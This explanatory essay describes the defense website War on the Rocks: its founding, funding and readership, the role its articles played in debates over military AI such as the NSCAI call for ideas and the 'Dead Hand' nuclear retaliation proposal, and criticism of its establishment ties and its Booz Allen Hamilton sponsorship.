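# War on the Rocks: its influence on defense professionals and the criticism of its AI coverage

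## What War on the Rocks is and why defense professionals read it

War on the Rocks is an American website and podcast network about war, strategy and foreign policy. Ryan Evans, a think-tank researcher who had worked for the US Army in Afghanistan, founded it in 2013. Officers, officials, veterans and scholars write its articles, and much of its audience comes from the same groups. It is one of the public forums for debate within the defense establishment, meaning the serving and former officials, officers, contractors, think tanks and war colleges that make and advise on defense policy.

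Artificial intelligence has become a regular subject of those arguments. War on the Rocks lists an article by the scholar Benjamin Jensen and Maj. Gen. Jake Kwon on AI and Army command, one on machine learning in the Marine Corps, and one by Michael Depp and Paul Scharre on AI and nuclear stability. The site has also published a proposal for an American "Dead Hand" to automate nuclear retaliation, and a call for ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018.

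In the dispute over this coverage, military AI means AI that armed forces use, for anything from paperwork and planning to targeting and weapons. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse, accident or its own conduct. The AI safety community consists of researchers, institutes and campaigners mainly concerned with that risk. An officer can write about military AI for years, on topics such as procurement or drone targeting, without discussing alignment.

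### How the site began and how it works

Evans had not planned a career in media. He took a master's degree at King's College London, worked at a think tank on radicalization, and in 2010 joined an Army program that sent people with social-science training to brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to his War on the Rocks biography, *Ryan Evans*, he was with the British-led Task Force Helmand. He told Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, that after he returned to Washington he heard the best talk about war over drinks with veterans and officials, while the publications he read mostly ran opinions by people in their twenties about countries they had never visited. He started a podcast in 2013 and added a website that July, as a hobby.

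The hobby ran on very little money. A Kickstarter campaign brought in $4,400, and in 2015 Evans raised another $60,000 through crowdfunding and $100,000 in seed money. In *Three Lessons on our Third Anniversary*, Evans (2016) described living close to the poverty line for three years and admitted that he had not understood he was starting a business. He did not pay his writers. In September 2016 he sold trial memberships through another crowdfunding campaign, which passed its $15,000 goal within a day and reached $37,835 in two weeks. Full membership opened in February 2017 at $4.99 a month or $50 a year and included a weekly webcast with experts and a private discussion forum. By March about 900 people were paying.

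Evans tells prospective members of War on the Rocks that they now get podcasts and newsletters other readers do not, at a price that rises every year. Anyone with a military or government email address gets a third off, and anyone with a university address gets half off. In 2019 the Bloomberg columnist Tobin Harshaw, in *Read This If You Want to Sound Smart on National Security*, praised the site for carrying no advertisements, which he thought kept it clear of conflicts of interest in a field full of powerful contractors. It now sells them, and its *Advertising* page offers sponsors a 30-second spot or a two-minute conversation with one of their executives in the main podcast. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton is a partner in the site's technology section, *Cogs of War*.

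The editors' criteria for what they publish follow from Evans's original complaint. *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting* requires authors to have personal experience of their subject. The surest qualifications are military service, a government career (internships do not count) and a record of peer-reviewed publication, though long periods abroad as an aid worker or journalist can also count. Students and doctoral candidates need something beyond their studies. The editors want commentary of 800 to 2,500 words that ends in a recommendation, and they do not accept news reporting or leaked classified material. They reject about 95 percent of submissions, but this is a poor measure of selectivity because they say most of the rejected authors had not followed the guidelines. Lately, the most common reason for rejection is prose that an AI wrote or helped to write.

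### The gap it filled

Evans felt that *Foreign Policy* and other commercial publications had stopped writing for people who worked on national security and had gone after a mass audience. An older complaint was about the military's own journals.

In Small Wars Journal's *Ideas Without Rank* (2026), David Maxwell, a retired Special Forces colonel, writes that before the attacks of September 11, 2001, serious debate about war went through service journals such as *Military Review* and *Proceedings*, academic quarterlies and think-tank reports. Publication took months and sometimes years, and junior officers rarely engaged directly with senior leaders. Email lists made exchange easier in the 1990s. Col. John Collins's Warlord Loop connected officers, scholars and reporters, and graduates of the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies traded lessons on their own list. In the mid-2000s Dave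 Dilegge and Bill Nagle, who had Marine Corps backgrounds and had worked as defense consultants, started the website Small Wars Journal and opened that kind of exchange to the public during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2009 the reporter Spencer Ackerman told Columbia Journalism Review that nobody could cover national security without refreshing the site obsessively, because it showed him what his sources were thinking.

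In Maxwell's account, War on the Rocks took over these habits in 2013 and added professional editing, a range of subjects well beyond Iraq and Afghanistan, and more relevance to policy. It was also fast. The editors say review and editing take between a day and a little over a week. Maxwell is Small Wars Journal's editor-at-large, so readers should be somewhat skeptical when he puts his own journal first, but less so when he credits a competitor. He gives no readership figures for either, and he doesn't mention that Small Wars Journal prided itself on disregarding an author's rank and title, whereas Evans almost required contributors to have credentials.

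Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, Maj. Zachary Griffiths and Capt. Theo Lipsky concluded in 2023 that the military profession does not read what it writes. They were making the case for the Harding Project, a campaign to revive the official journals. Four of the Army's branch magazines, *Infantry*, *Armor*, *Engineer* and *Field Artillery*, averaged six downloads and 1,287 hits per issue on the military's media distribution site in 2022 and 2023. In a sample of 9,014 citations by military authors, only 254, or 2.8 percent, were to professional military writing. Many of the magazines were published as bulky PDFs that worked poorly on phones and in search engines.

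These figures are weak evidence for why War on the Rocks succeeded. The download counts cover a single distribution site, and the two officers were arguing for reform. The counts also date from almost a decade after Evans began, so low readership could as easily be the result of readers having left for newer outlets. Griffiths and Lipsky only suggest that weak engagement with the field may send readers to other outlets, such as War on the Rocks. The longer trend they report is a better explanation. Between 1982 and 2020, four branch magazines published fewer issues and fewer pages, came out less regularly, and lost all their uniformed editors. An officer with an argument to make in 2013 therefore had good reason to look for a publisher outside the Army.

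### How strong the evidence of its standing is

Access to senior leaders is the best-documented part of the site's appeal. Evans told Nieman Lab that Gen. Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, contacted the site in late 2013 to arrange an interview, his first on any podcast. By Evans's account, Dempsey saw the site as the surest way to reach ordinary servicemembers. *A Conversation with the Chairman* (Evans and Fritz, 2014), recorded in Dempsey's office, appeared on February 25, 2014, less than eight months after the site opened. It covers military professionalism, pay, schooling, and why strategy rarely follows a plan drawn backward from a fixed end state. The transcript confirms the interview and its date, but Evans is the source for the claim that it was Dempsey's first podcast and for why he chose this one. The Substack writer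 datarepublican, who attacks the site in *The Blob Eats Its Own* (2026), nonetheless accepts the story and counts the interview as proof of credibility that Evans had earned.

Guests on the original *War on the Rocks* podcast have included Adm. Linda Fagan when she was commandant of the Coast Guard, and in 2025 Evans interviewed Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, vice commander of Special Operations Command, before a live audience in Tampa, according to War on the Rocks episode notes. These appearances show that commanders want to reach this audience, but the evidence that they read the articles is mostly Evans's opinion. He said in 2017 that he was "fairly certain" Secretary of Defense James Mattis read them.

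An Air Force officer writing as "Ned Stark" criticized his service in a War on the Rocks article that within days became the site's most read in a very long time. Gen. David Goldfein, the Air Force chief of staff, answered him in writing and on the podcast, and offered him a job at the Pentagon. The officer declined, as Evans told Harshaw in 2019. A service chief's public response to a particular article is much better evidence that the site is read than a guest list is. The subject was promotions and leadership, though, so the case does not show that articles on AI get the same attention.

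Scholars and journalists also speak well of the site, though some of them have ties to it. The international relations scholar James Goldgeier (Goldgeier, in *Policy Roundtable*) called it "highly influential in the defense community", but he said so in a parenthesis, without evidence, in the *Texas National Security Review*, a journal that War on the Rocks had co-founded. In 2016 Evans asked contributors why they wrote without pay, and they mentioned careful editing, more comments than they got elsewhere, invitations to lecture, and readers inside the government. But they had already chosen to write for him, and he picked which answers to print. Harshaw had no evident tie to the site, so his praise is worth more. He usually recommended it to people who asked what to read on national security, though he would not vouch for its boast about the unmatched experience of its contributors.

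War on the Rocks no longer appears to be connected with the *Texas National Security Review*. The University of Texas announced the venture in the Clements Center's *University of Texas teams up with War on the Rocks* (2017), and Evans described the journal as a hybrid of peer-reviewed publication and policy journal. In August 2024 the Asia Policy Program's *Announcing Sheena Chestnut Greitens as the Editor-in-Chief* (2024) still called it a joint partnership. By November 2025 the directors of two university centers were introducing a redesigned journal in *The Changing Face of War—And of Our Work* (Klein and Maguire, 2025). The journal now names the University of Texas System as its funder, the two centers as its overseers and the university's press as its publisher. War on the Rocks reportedly handed over the journal in February 2025, which fits between these notices, though none of them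 gives that date.

The evidence that *War on the Rocks* is used in military education is weak, because none of it shows that classes read its articles. Its founder, Evans, gave cadets and faculty tips on submitting articles at a Modern War Institute workshop. In April 2016 he spoke to students and faculty at the Naval Postgraduate School, and the Navy's write-up called his site "widely read" (Ehrlich (2016), in *War on the Rocks Founder Speaks at NWC Faculty Seminar*). West Point's Lieber Institute, which specializes in the law of war, credits his writing rules and those of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as an inspiration for its *Submissions Guidelines*.

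A reading list would be better evidence, and one recent list counts mildly against the site. In March 2026 the Donovan Research Library at Fort Benning, the Army's infantry and armor school, issued a bibliography titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that contains no War on the Rocks articles. It does include a book by Scharre, who has written for the site, and several articles from the Army's branch journals, which the Harding Project has gathered on a new website. It also includes two books that treat catastrophic AI risk as a serious concern, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. The librarians drew mainly on their own catalog and subscription databases and warned that the selection was far from comprehensive, so they could easily have left out a free commentary site, and one library's list is not enough to show what war colleges assign.

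Audience size is the hardest thing to establish, because no independent survey of the site's readership appears to exist. Evans reported in 2017 that current and former military made up about 40 percent of readers, and that readers ranked the site above the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC, though the ranking came from a survey of people who already read it. The latest public membership count, 900, is also from 2017. The newest figure, from the site's advertising page, is up to 100,000 listeners per podcast episode, which is a maximum rather than an average. The same page lists newsletter readers only in the "thousands". Small Wars Journal's *Organizational Partnership* page advertises more than 800,000 users a year, but that is also a pitch to sponsors, and yearly website visitors are not comparable with listeners to an episode.

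Evans wanted readers who worked on national security. In 2016, 122 Republican national security figures published an open letter against Donald Trump on the site. It drew readers from around the world, but Evans dismissed most of them as "garbage traffic". By his standard, a few thousand readers in the right national security jobs would count as success, and total traffic would not show whether the site had reached them.

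Nearly all of this concerns American readers. The editors tell authors that most readers are in the United States and that the rest of the readership is "robust" and global, but they give no numbers. The clearest sign of allied interest comes from Britain, where the editors of the Wavell Room, a military discussion site, tell contributors to read War on the Rocks and say they largely borrowed its writing rules. They also call it a partner, so this praise is again not independent. There are no public figures for how many serving officers in Britain or any other allied country read it.

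## How its articles have entered official debate on military AI

Two episodes from the summer of 2019 show how War on the Rocks has reached officials who make decisions about military AI. In July, the heads of a congressional commission used the site to ask its readers for ideas. In August, two teachers of nuclear strategy suggested there that the United States might need a computer able to order nuclear retaliation, and the Pentagon's AI chief responded publicly the next month. An article can strongly influence which questions people discuss without anyone adopting its answer, though the two are easy to confuse.

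### The commission's call for ideas

The NSCAI's chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its vice-chairman was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In *In Search of Ideas*, published on July 18, 2019, Work and Schmidt (2019) asked for papers that would shake the commission's assumptions. They promised that their staff would read every article War on the Rocks published in the series and that at least two contributors would speak to the commissioners.

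They set five groups of questions. The first was about whether AI would change war's character or its nature, how it would affect rivalry short of armed conflict, and what might happen if the United States failed to develop it. They were willing to accept a short story on that last point. The second was about which capabilities the government should build and what kinds of experts it should hire. The third covered research, infrastructure, purchasing and data. The fourth was about which international norms the country should promote and how far it should disentangle its AI work from that of its adversaries. The last covered the private sector, educating leaders and citizens, and getting the public, users and allies to trust military AI.

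Some of the replies objected to the questions. Brady and Perkins (2019), veterans working in technology in Seattle, wrote in *Doors of Perception* that the biggest obstacle to military AI was the culture of the armed forces. They wanted the services to begin with dull administrative work, such as the printed leave requests that sailors still submitted. They also proposed their own questions, starting with how military AI might develop dangerously or unpredictably and how the United States could prevent it. Work and Schmidt had raised ethics under infrastructure and data but had not asked about this danger.

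The promise to read everything covered only published articles, and the series followed the site's normal submission rules. War on the Rocks' editors, who strongly prefer writers with credentials, therefore decided which papers the commission's staff had to read. This arrangement was poorly suited to Work and Schmidt's stated aim of hearing as wide a range of views as possible. Ten months later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) formally asked the general public for comments, which had to arrive by September 30 to be considered for its final report.

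The call reached people beyond the site's usual readers. On a web forum used by the AI safety community, a member summarized the five groups of questions and encouraged others to write, as a fairly easy way to put their views on AI's risks before people who would recommend policy. It is unclear whether any forum members wrote in response.

The fullest account of the replies comes from RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon. RAND (2020) held an internal competition and placed nine essays in War on the Rocks and one in *The Strategy Bridge*, another national security publication. It called War on the Rocks the commission's "media partner". Danielle Tarraf warned that the science of verifying algorithms was still inadequate. Rand Waltzman and Thomas Szayna wanted the government to treat security flaws in machine learning as a critical national concern. Patrick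 Roberts proposed an "AI for Peace" program based on seventy years of governing nuclear technology, with human control, an off switch and perhaps inspections. Jasmin Leveille argued that the government would risk little by releasing its military algorithms unless it was far ahead of other developers or far behind them.

The other six RAND essays were mostly about fighting and staffing. Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal expected AI to add to the fog of war, because machines could plan deceptions. Christopher Paul and Marek Posard wrote about technologies that exploit how poorly people judge what is real, and Andrew Lohn used chess to suggest that AI might help the weaker side find new moves. Daniel Egel and three colleagues thought AI would change irregular warfare gradually. Thomas Hamilton asked how to train and organize robot soldiers, and James Ryseff asked how the Pentagon could win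 recruits from technology companies. There appears to be no published total for the whole series, so RAND's share is unknown.

The commission's work shows little sign of the essays. In its endnotes, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (November 2019) cites at least four War on the Rocks articles, all published after the call. It cites one by Zachary Kallenborn and one by Raphael Loss and Joseph Johnson to show that experts disagree about whether AI could find an enemy's hidden nuclear forces. It cites Jacob Ware for one view of how terrorists might use AI, and Margarita Konaev and Samuel Bendett for the poor performance of some Russian combat robots. None of the four articles is among RAND's ten, and they may not have been responses to the call. The commission used them as background on threats, in a report with more than 200 endnotes.

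An appendix lists many of the organizations that the commission's staff consulted. It includes RAND but not War on the Rocks, though the staff compiled it mainly from briefings, and a site that only carried essays would have had no reason to give one. In February 2020, RAND was still describing the promised meetings with commissioners as the next phase. The commission's *Final Report* mentions hundreds of contacts across business, academia, civil society and government, which is too general to credit any one group of authors. Schmidt and Work returned to the site in May 2021 to discuss that report on its podcast, in the episode *Oh My, AI* (2021), so they evidently thought its audience worth addressing at both the start and end of their work.

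### The "Dead Hand" article

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" in August 2019 without an official invitation. Both had academic posts and worked on nuclear deterrence, and Lowther taught courses for the Air Force. The article covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. Air University, the Air Force's center for professional education, keeps a copy on its website. McGiffin's employer, the Air Force Institute of Technology, is part of Air University, so the copy is less of an endorsement than it would be from an unconnected institution.

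Lowther and McGiffin began with the shrinking time available to respond to an attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched ones to about 15. A RAND engineer they quoted said a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could arrive by routes that radar covers badly. In that time, the country has to detect the attack, the president has to decide on a response, and someone has to direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin feared that the existing system, much of it from the Cold War, could no longer complete all three steps in time. They argued that deterrence would weaken if an adversary came to believe this too.

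They offered four options. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could place its own missiles close to its adversaries, so that those adversaries would feel the same pressure and perhaps negotiate. Or it could build an NC3 system based on AI. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, pick a fitting response and order it.

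The title came from Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had a part in any launch. Lowther and McGiffin said their system would go further by choosing the response based on its own assessment of the attack. They also gave reasons for caution. AI often failed, they wrote, and could not learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learns the board game Go. They added that readers should not dismiss experts' fears that designers might lose control of what they built.

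The first prominent response came from outside the site. On August 30, Field (2019) reported the proposal in *Strangelove redux*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine best known for its warnings about nuclear war. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated attacks, since no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Horowitz was also worried about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five incoming missiles was false. Horowitz feared that a future officer in Petrov's position would defer to the computer, or that no person would be there to judge the warning.

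War on the Rocks published its own rebuttal, *Whither Skynet?*, on September 11. In it, O'Brien (2019), a contributing editor of the site and an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, denied that the danger was new, noting that submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He also discussed two Russian weapons. He wrote that the Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but gives leaders more time to act because it is slower over a long flight, and that the Poseidon torpedo could threaten ports but not a command post in Nebraska.

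That last point only partly helps O'Brien's case. If Washington has long been open to attack with very little warning, the shortage of time is real even though it is old. His second argument was stronger. He said an automated system would perform worst in a crisis, because an enemy would feed it false data beforehand and then destroy the sensors and communications it relied on, whereas in Go both players can always see the whole board. He wanted AI only to aid decisions, and suggested cheaper ways to gain time, such as mobile command posts and restoring mid-air refueling to the president's plane.

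Horowitz's more basic objection was that missile submarines at sea should survive a first strike, so the president could retaliate later rather than within six minutes. This holds even if Lowther and McGiffin were right about every new Russian weapon. They had already argued in their original article that relying on a second strike means accepting the first, with enormous numbers of American dead and perhaps no surviving leadership. But an automatic launch would not stop the incoming missiles either. It would help only by deterring the attack, and the submarines already do much of that.

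Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, responded to the article more briefly. He told an intelligence conference at Georgetown University in September that he had read it, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he said. He told the audience that nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the Defense Department, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated, and that his center had no part in modernizing it. His remarks are direct evidence that an article on AI reached the official responsible for the subject and that he rejected its idea outright.

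The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the article had caused a stir among senior military leaders. Its critique of putting AI into NC3, *Bad Idea*, names only one of them, Shanahan. The critique grants that Lowther and McGiffin may have been right about warning time but rejects their remedy. One of its examples is a test in which Amazon's facial recognition software matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had used a confidence threshold of 80 percent, while it advised 95 percent for police work.

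Lowther (2019) answered the critics on October 4, again on War on the Rocks, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He said he and McGiffin had picked a provocative title to draw readers to a neglected subject, and that the response had been "mostly critical". He argued that the critics had attacked a straw man, since AI was one of four options, people make mistakes too, and any AI system would need layers of safeguards like those that have so far prevented a nuclear accident.

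The complaint is partly fair. The original article does say that its authors' main concern was shrinking time, not which option the country chose. But they proposed an automated response in their opening paragraphs, well before the other three options, and their title presented it as something America needs, so critics who took it for the main proposal did not misread the article. Lowther himself considered the effort a failure because it did not lead to the discussion of aging communications systems he had wanted.

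### The question that outlasted the proposal

A better discussion began a month later on the same site. In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) rejected a dead hand but also had little patience with jokes about the Terminator films. Philip Reiner had worked at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, and both worked at Technology for Global Security, a San Francisco Bay Area think tank. They wrote that nuclear command, control and communications already contained older kinds of AI and would get newer ones, so the useful question was where to use AI, how much of it to use and at what risk.

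From public sources, Reiner and Wehsener identified about 99 of the systems that make up American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). After interviewing experts, they judged that 39 percent were plausible candidates for deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. Estimates of the total run as high as 240 systems, which would make about 93 candidates if classified systems resemble the ones outsiders can identify. None of the designers they spoke to had said they planned to use deep learning in these systems. Reiner and Wehsener also took Lowther and McGiffin's article as a sign of an intense argument inside the government. Public remarks by Gen. John Hyten, the former head of US Strategic Command, who expected AI to play an important part in NC3, gave this reading some support, but they reported no inside knowledge of such an argument.

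In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nothing links their statement to the article published five years earlier. In a 2022 United Nations paper, the United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep human control over nuclear decisions, which they called long-standing policy.

By 2025, hardly anyone was defending an automated launch. CSIS held a public debate on AI in NC3 that January, which it published as *PONI Live Debate* (2025), and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that neither side wanted AI to decide on a nuclear strike. That June, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, claimed that no "serious proposal" to give a computer that decision had ever emerged. The journal had been War on the Rocks' partner, so its contributor either had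 forgotten Lowther and McGiffin's proposal or did not consider it serious.

The same contributor pointed out a weakness in promises of human control. If software handles everything from the satellite data to a confident recommendation on the president's desk, a human still makes the decision but can base it only on what the software supplies. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. An AI given only the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real.

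Shanahan, who had retired from the Air Force, took up the same problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), citing Depp and Scharre's 2024 War on the Rocks article. He no longer thought automated launch was the difficult part, since governments could forbid it. He was more concerned about AI in intelligence analysis, conventional weapons and office software, where errors could pass from one system to another and shape what a president believes without anyone realizing that AI was involved. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications. That is hard to reconcile with testimony he quotes from March 2025, in which Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI to speed up decisions while keeping it under human authority.

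War on the Rocks had some influence on the agenda in both cases, but less than the attention to its articles suggests. Schmidt and Work wrote the commission's questions, and the site's editors only chose among the answers. Lowther and McGiffin raised their own question and got a general to respond, but the Pentagon was already modernizing NC3 and would have had to consider AI's place in it anyway. Their critics then argued about who should launch the missiles, although Lowther had wanted to discuss warning time. No official is known to have adopted a War on the Rocks author's recommendation in either case.

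## The criticism that it speaks for the defense establishment

Most of the people arguing in these two episodes had worked for the institutions they were writing about. The charge that War on the Rocks speaks for the defense establishment can refer to those ties. It can also mean that a contractor pays for part of the site, or that the site defends a consensus it once set out to challenge. The first two claims are easy to document, but the third is harder because the critics don't agree on what the consensus is.

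### Insiders as authors

The slogan of War on the Rocks is "National security. For insiders. By insiders." Insiders bring expertise. O'Brien, for example, could answer the "Dead Hand" proposal weapon by weapon because he analyzed such weapons for a living. But the editors' experience requirements also keep people out. A campaigner against autonomous weapons who had never worked in government or a war zone, or published research, would have a hard time getting an article accepted.

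Two passages in War on the Rocks' submission rules show how close the editors feel to the institutions they cover. The rules require authors to pitch their own articles instead of leaving it to a press officer, but exempt senior military and political leaders. The editors also say that many contributors identify with the US government and its military, and add, "We do too," though they say this while telling authors not to write "we" when they mean the government.

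War on the Rocks answers the charge of narrowness on its *About* page, which describes contributors from many countries and from "all political parties and none." That is a weak answer on AI, since Republicans and Democrats can easily agree that the United States should build military AI quickly. The articles are a better answer, because insiders disagreed sharply in them about whether a computer should ever order a nuclear strike, and "Ned Stark" strongly criticized the Air Force while serving in it. But he needed a pen name to do it, and Evans told Harshaw in 2019 that the site had allowed one only three times. Nobody appears to have counted the site's AI authors by employer or by what they recommend, so judgments about how narrow the range is still rest on impressions.

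The invitation to write for Cogs of War is narrower than War on the Rocks' general one. *Contribute to Cogs of War* asks for submissions from technologists and industry leaders, investors, policymakers, civil servants, servicemembers and analysts. Apart from the analysts, nearly all of these groups make, fund, buy or use military technology.

### Booz Allen Hamilton's money

*Introducing Cogs of War* (Evans, 2025) announced the new section and its partnership with Booz Allen Hamilton on June 3, 2025, six years after Harshaw praised the site for carrying no advertisements. Evans wrote that the firm's support provided the "essential resources" and that its expertise would help the partners find neglected topics, which means the sponsor can suggest subjects. He also wrote that War on the Rocks "retains ultimate editorial control" and that Booz Allen wanted it that way. He did not say how much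 the firm pays or whether it sees articles before publication.

He said the partners agree that the American defense industry urgently needs renewal and that the country's military technology must stay well ahead of its rivals'. A sponsor has little reason to interfere with editors who already hold these views. Editorial control prevents a sponsor from giving orders, but it doesn't correct an assumption that the sponsor and editors share.

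Booz Allen sells AI and computing to the military, so it generally stands to gain when the Pentagon buys more AI. Its portable EdgeXtend system provides cloud computing where connections are poor or cut off. In its magazine, the firm promotes a partnership with Shield AI, whose software flies aircraft, singly or in swarms, where an enemy is jamming communications. The essay by datarepublican puts the firm's active government contracts in the billions of dollars but does not give a separate figure for AI.

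Booz Allen's sponsorship is most visible on the podcast. In August 2025 Evans interviewed the company's chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, for the War on the Rocks episode *Moving at the Speed of War* (2025), which also went out on the site's main podcast feed. In April 2026 he hosted *Why Booz Allen is Partnering With One of the World's Most Important VC Firms* (Cronin, Pippert and Evans, 2026), about a new partnership between Booz Allen and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His guests were Bryce Pippert of Booz Allen and Matt Cronin of Andreessen Horowitz. The episode's written description does not mention that Booz Allen supports the show, although the show's general listing does. The site also promises guests that they won't be asked "gotcha" questions. When an executive explains his company's latest deal to a host whose section the company funds, the interview comes close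 to advertising, even if Evans chose the subject himself.

The articles are harder to judge. In *Swarms are For Agents, Not Just Drones*, published by War on the Rocks in September 2025, Ben Van Roo urges the government to deploy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. He would start with paperwork and aim to save 10 to 20 percent of the administrative day. He wants the agents managed through a "control plane," software that gives each agent an identity, limits its tools, records its actions and includes a kill switch. He also wants agencies to refuse contracts that prevent them from connecting a model to their other software.

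Van Roo is the chief executive of Legion Intelligence. He tells readers that he has a commercial stake in the debate, and his biography describes Legion as an agentic AI platform built for the Defense Department. This disclosure is clear but incomplete. In *Legion Secures Contract Extension with USSOCOM*, Legion Intelligence calls itself an "agent-orchestration platform," which is very close to what he recommends the government acquire. Taylor (2025), in *Generative AI contract extended between Legion and USSOCOM for secure network operations*, reported the extension with US Special Operations Command four months before Van Roo's article appeared, but he did not mention it. His advice may still be good, and some of it, such as having the government own the control layer and the records, would make the government less dependent on any one vendor. But his conflict of interest comes from his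 own company and would exist without any money from Booz Allen.

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), published in the same section in October, involves a different sort of interest. Gabe Arrington is an Air Force colonel. He is chief of disruptive technologies at Air Force headquarters, according to *Colonel Gabe S. Arrington*, a profile by CNAS, a think tank where he was a fellow. He and Josh Richards argue that AI should shrink the parts of a military headquarters that produce information and leave largely intact the parts that coordinate it and are responsible for it. They want the Pentagon to test this in one headquarters first.

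Their main example is a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base. An AI system drew up plans in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans that human planners produced in about 19 minutes. Richards and Arrington note that the vendor had cleaned and prepared the data beforehand, and that one operator called the result an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. They also warn that a headquarters with too few people may fail when it loses a network link or a section chief. An advertisement would have left out these caveats. A pilot program would suit companies that sell AI to headquarters, probably including Booz Allen, but an officer with Arrington's job could be expected to propose one anyway.

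*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), published three weeks earlier, is the best counterexample to the idea that the sponsor determines the editorial position. It discussed the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and which runs Anthropic's Claude. The system helped generate and rank targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Dan Summers argued that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. In British practice, a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise. Summers feared that speed would leave too little room for the policy adviser's judgment, which matters because a lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local population against it. He wanted allied governments to agree now on which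 judgments humans must continue to make.

A section that printed only sales pitches would not have run this article. But it is limited evidence of independence, because the system in question belongs to Palantir and Anthropic. An article in Cogs of War criticizing Booz Allen's own products would be much stronger evidence.

Proving bias would require inside evidence, such as a contract giving Booz Allen a say over drafts, messages in which the firm asked for changes, or a record of the editors rejecting good articles because they would annoy the firm. Outsiders could run a rougher test by comparing how often the site's AI articles recommended buying more AI before and after June 2025. They would also need to compare Cogs of War with the ordinary commentary section, which still runs articles on AI, including *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Even a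 clear shift would be hard to attribute to the sponsor, since the Pentagon's own demand for AI grew over the same period.

### Which consensus?

The fullest attack on the site itself comes from the political right and started with a dispute over the military's war colleges. In March 2026, War on the Rocks published a rebuttal to an *American Greatness* article endorsing Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's review of those colleges. The rebuttal printed the real name of the article's author, a retired Army officer who writes under a pen name. According to datarepublican, it gave no reason for doing so. The site offers its own contributors pen names when publication would put their careers or safety at serious risk, but its rules do not cover the pen names of people who write elsewhere. If there was no reason to name the officer, the complaint is fair, but it has little to do with the site's AI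 coverage.

From this case, datarepublican argues more broadly that a publication founded to question Washington's foreign policy consensus now protects it. *Introducing War on the Rocks* (Evans, 2013) promised debate "through a realist lens." Realism is the school of thought that explains world politics mainly by states' struggles for power. As its main evidence, the essay reports that archived copies of the publication's About page included the phrase on March 21, 2022, but not the next day, less than four weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

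The essay is right that War on the Rocks no longer says its contributors hold a "loosely realist" view; it now says they have only experience in common. Most of the realist ideas remain, however. The site still tells readers that "fear, honor, and interest" drive relations between states, and still quotes the realist scholar Hans Morgenthau's definition of power. The change in how the site presents itself is real, but the essay's explanation, that realism had become embarrassing after the invasion, is a guess based on the date.

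The claim that insiders captured an outsider publication also fits poorly with the site's first day, when it ran a book review by Adm. James Stavridis, who had just stepped down as NATO's top commander. As evidence of the later decline, the essay lists four article titles as what the site publishes "now," but the newest is from January 2022. Evans himself told Harshaw in 2019 that the foreign policy establishment was incapable of making choices and that Afghanistan had been a "spectacular failure across three presidents." He thought Trump was right about many things but was the worst possible person to act on them.

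Much of the remaining argument is about connections between people and institutions. The essay notes that Nadia Schadlow was a senior editor at the site from November 2015 until early 2017 while working for the Smith Richardson Foundation, which funds think tanks whose staff write for the site. It concedes that no document shows she favored them. It also puts much weight on the *Texas National Security Review*, whose editor holds a post at the Army War College, but the journal and the site appear to have separated a year before the quarrel.

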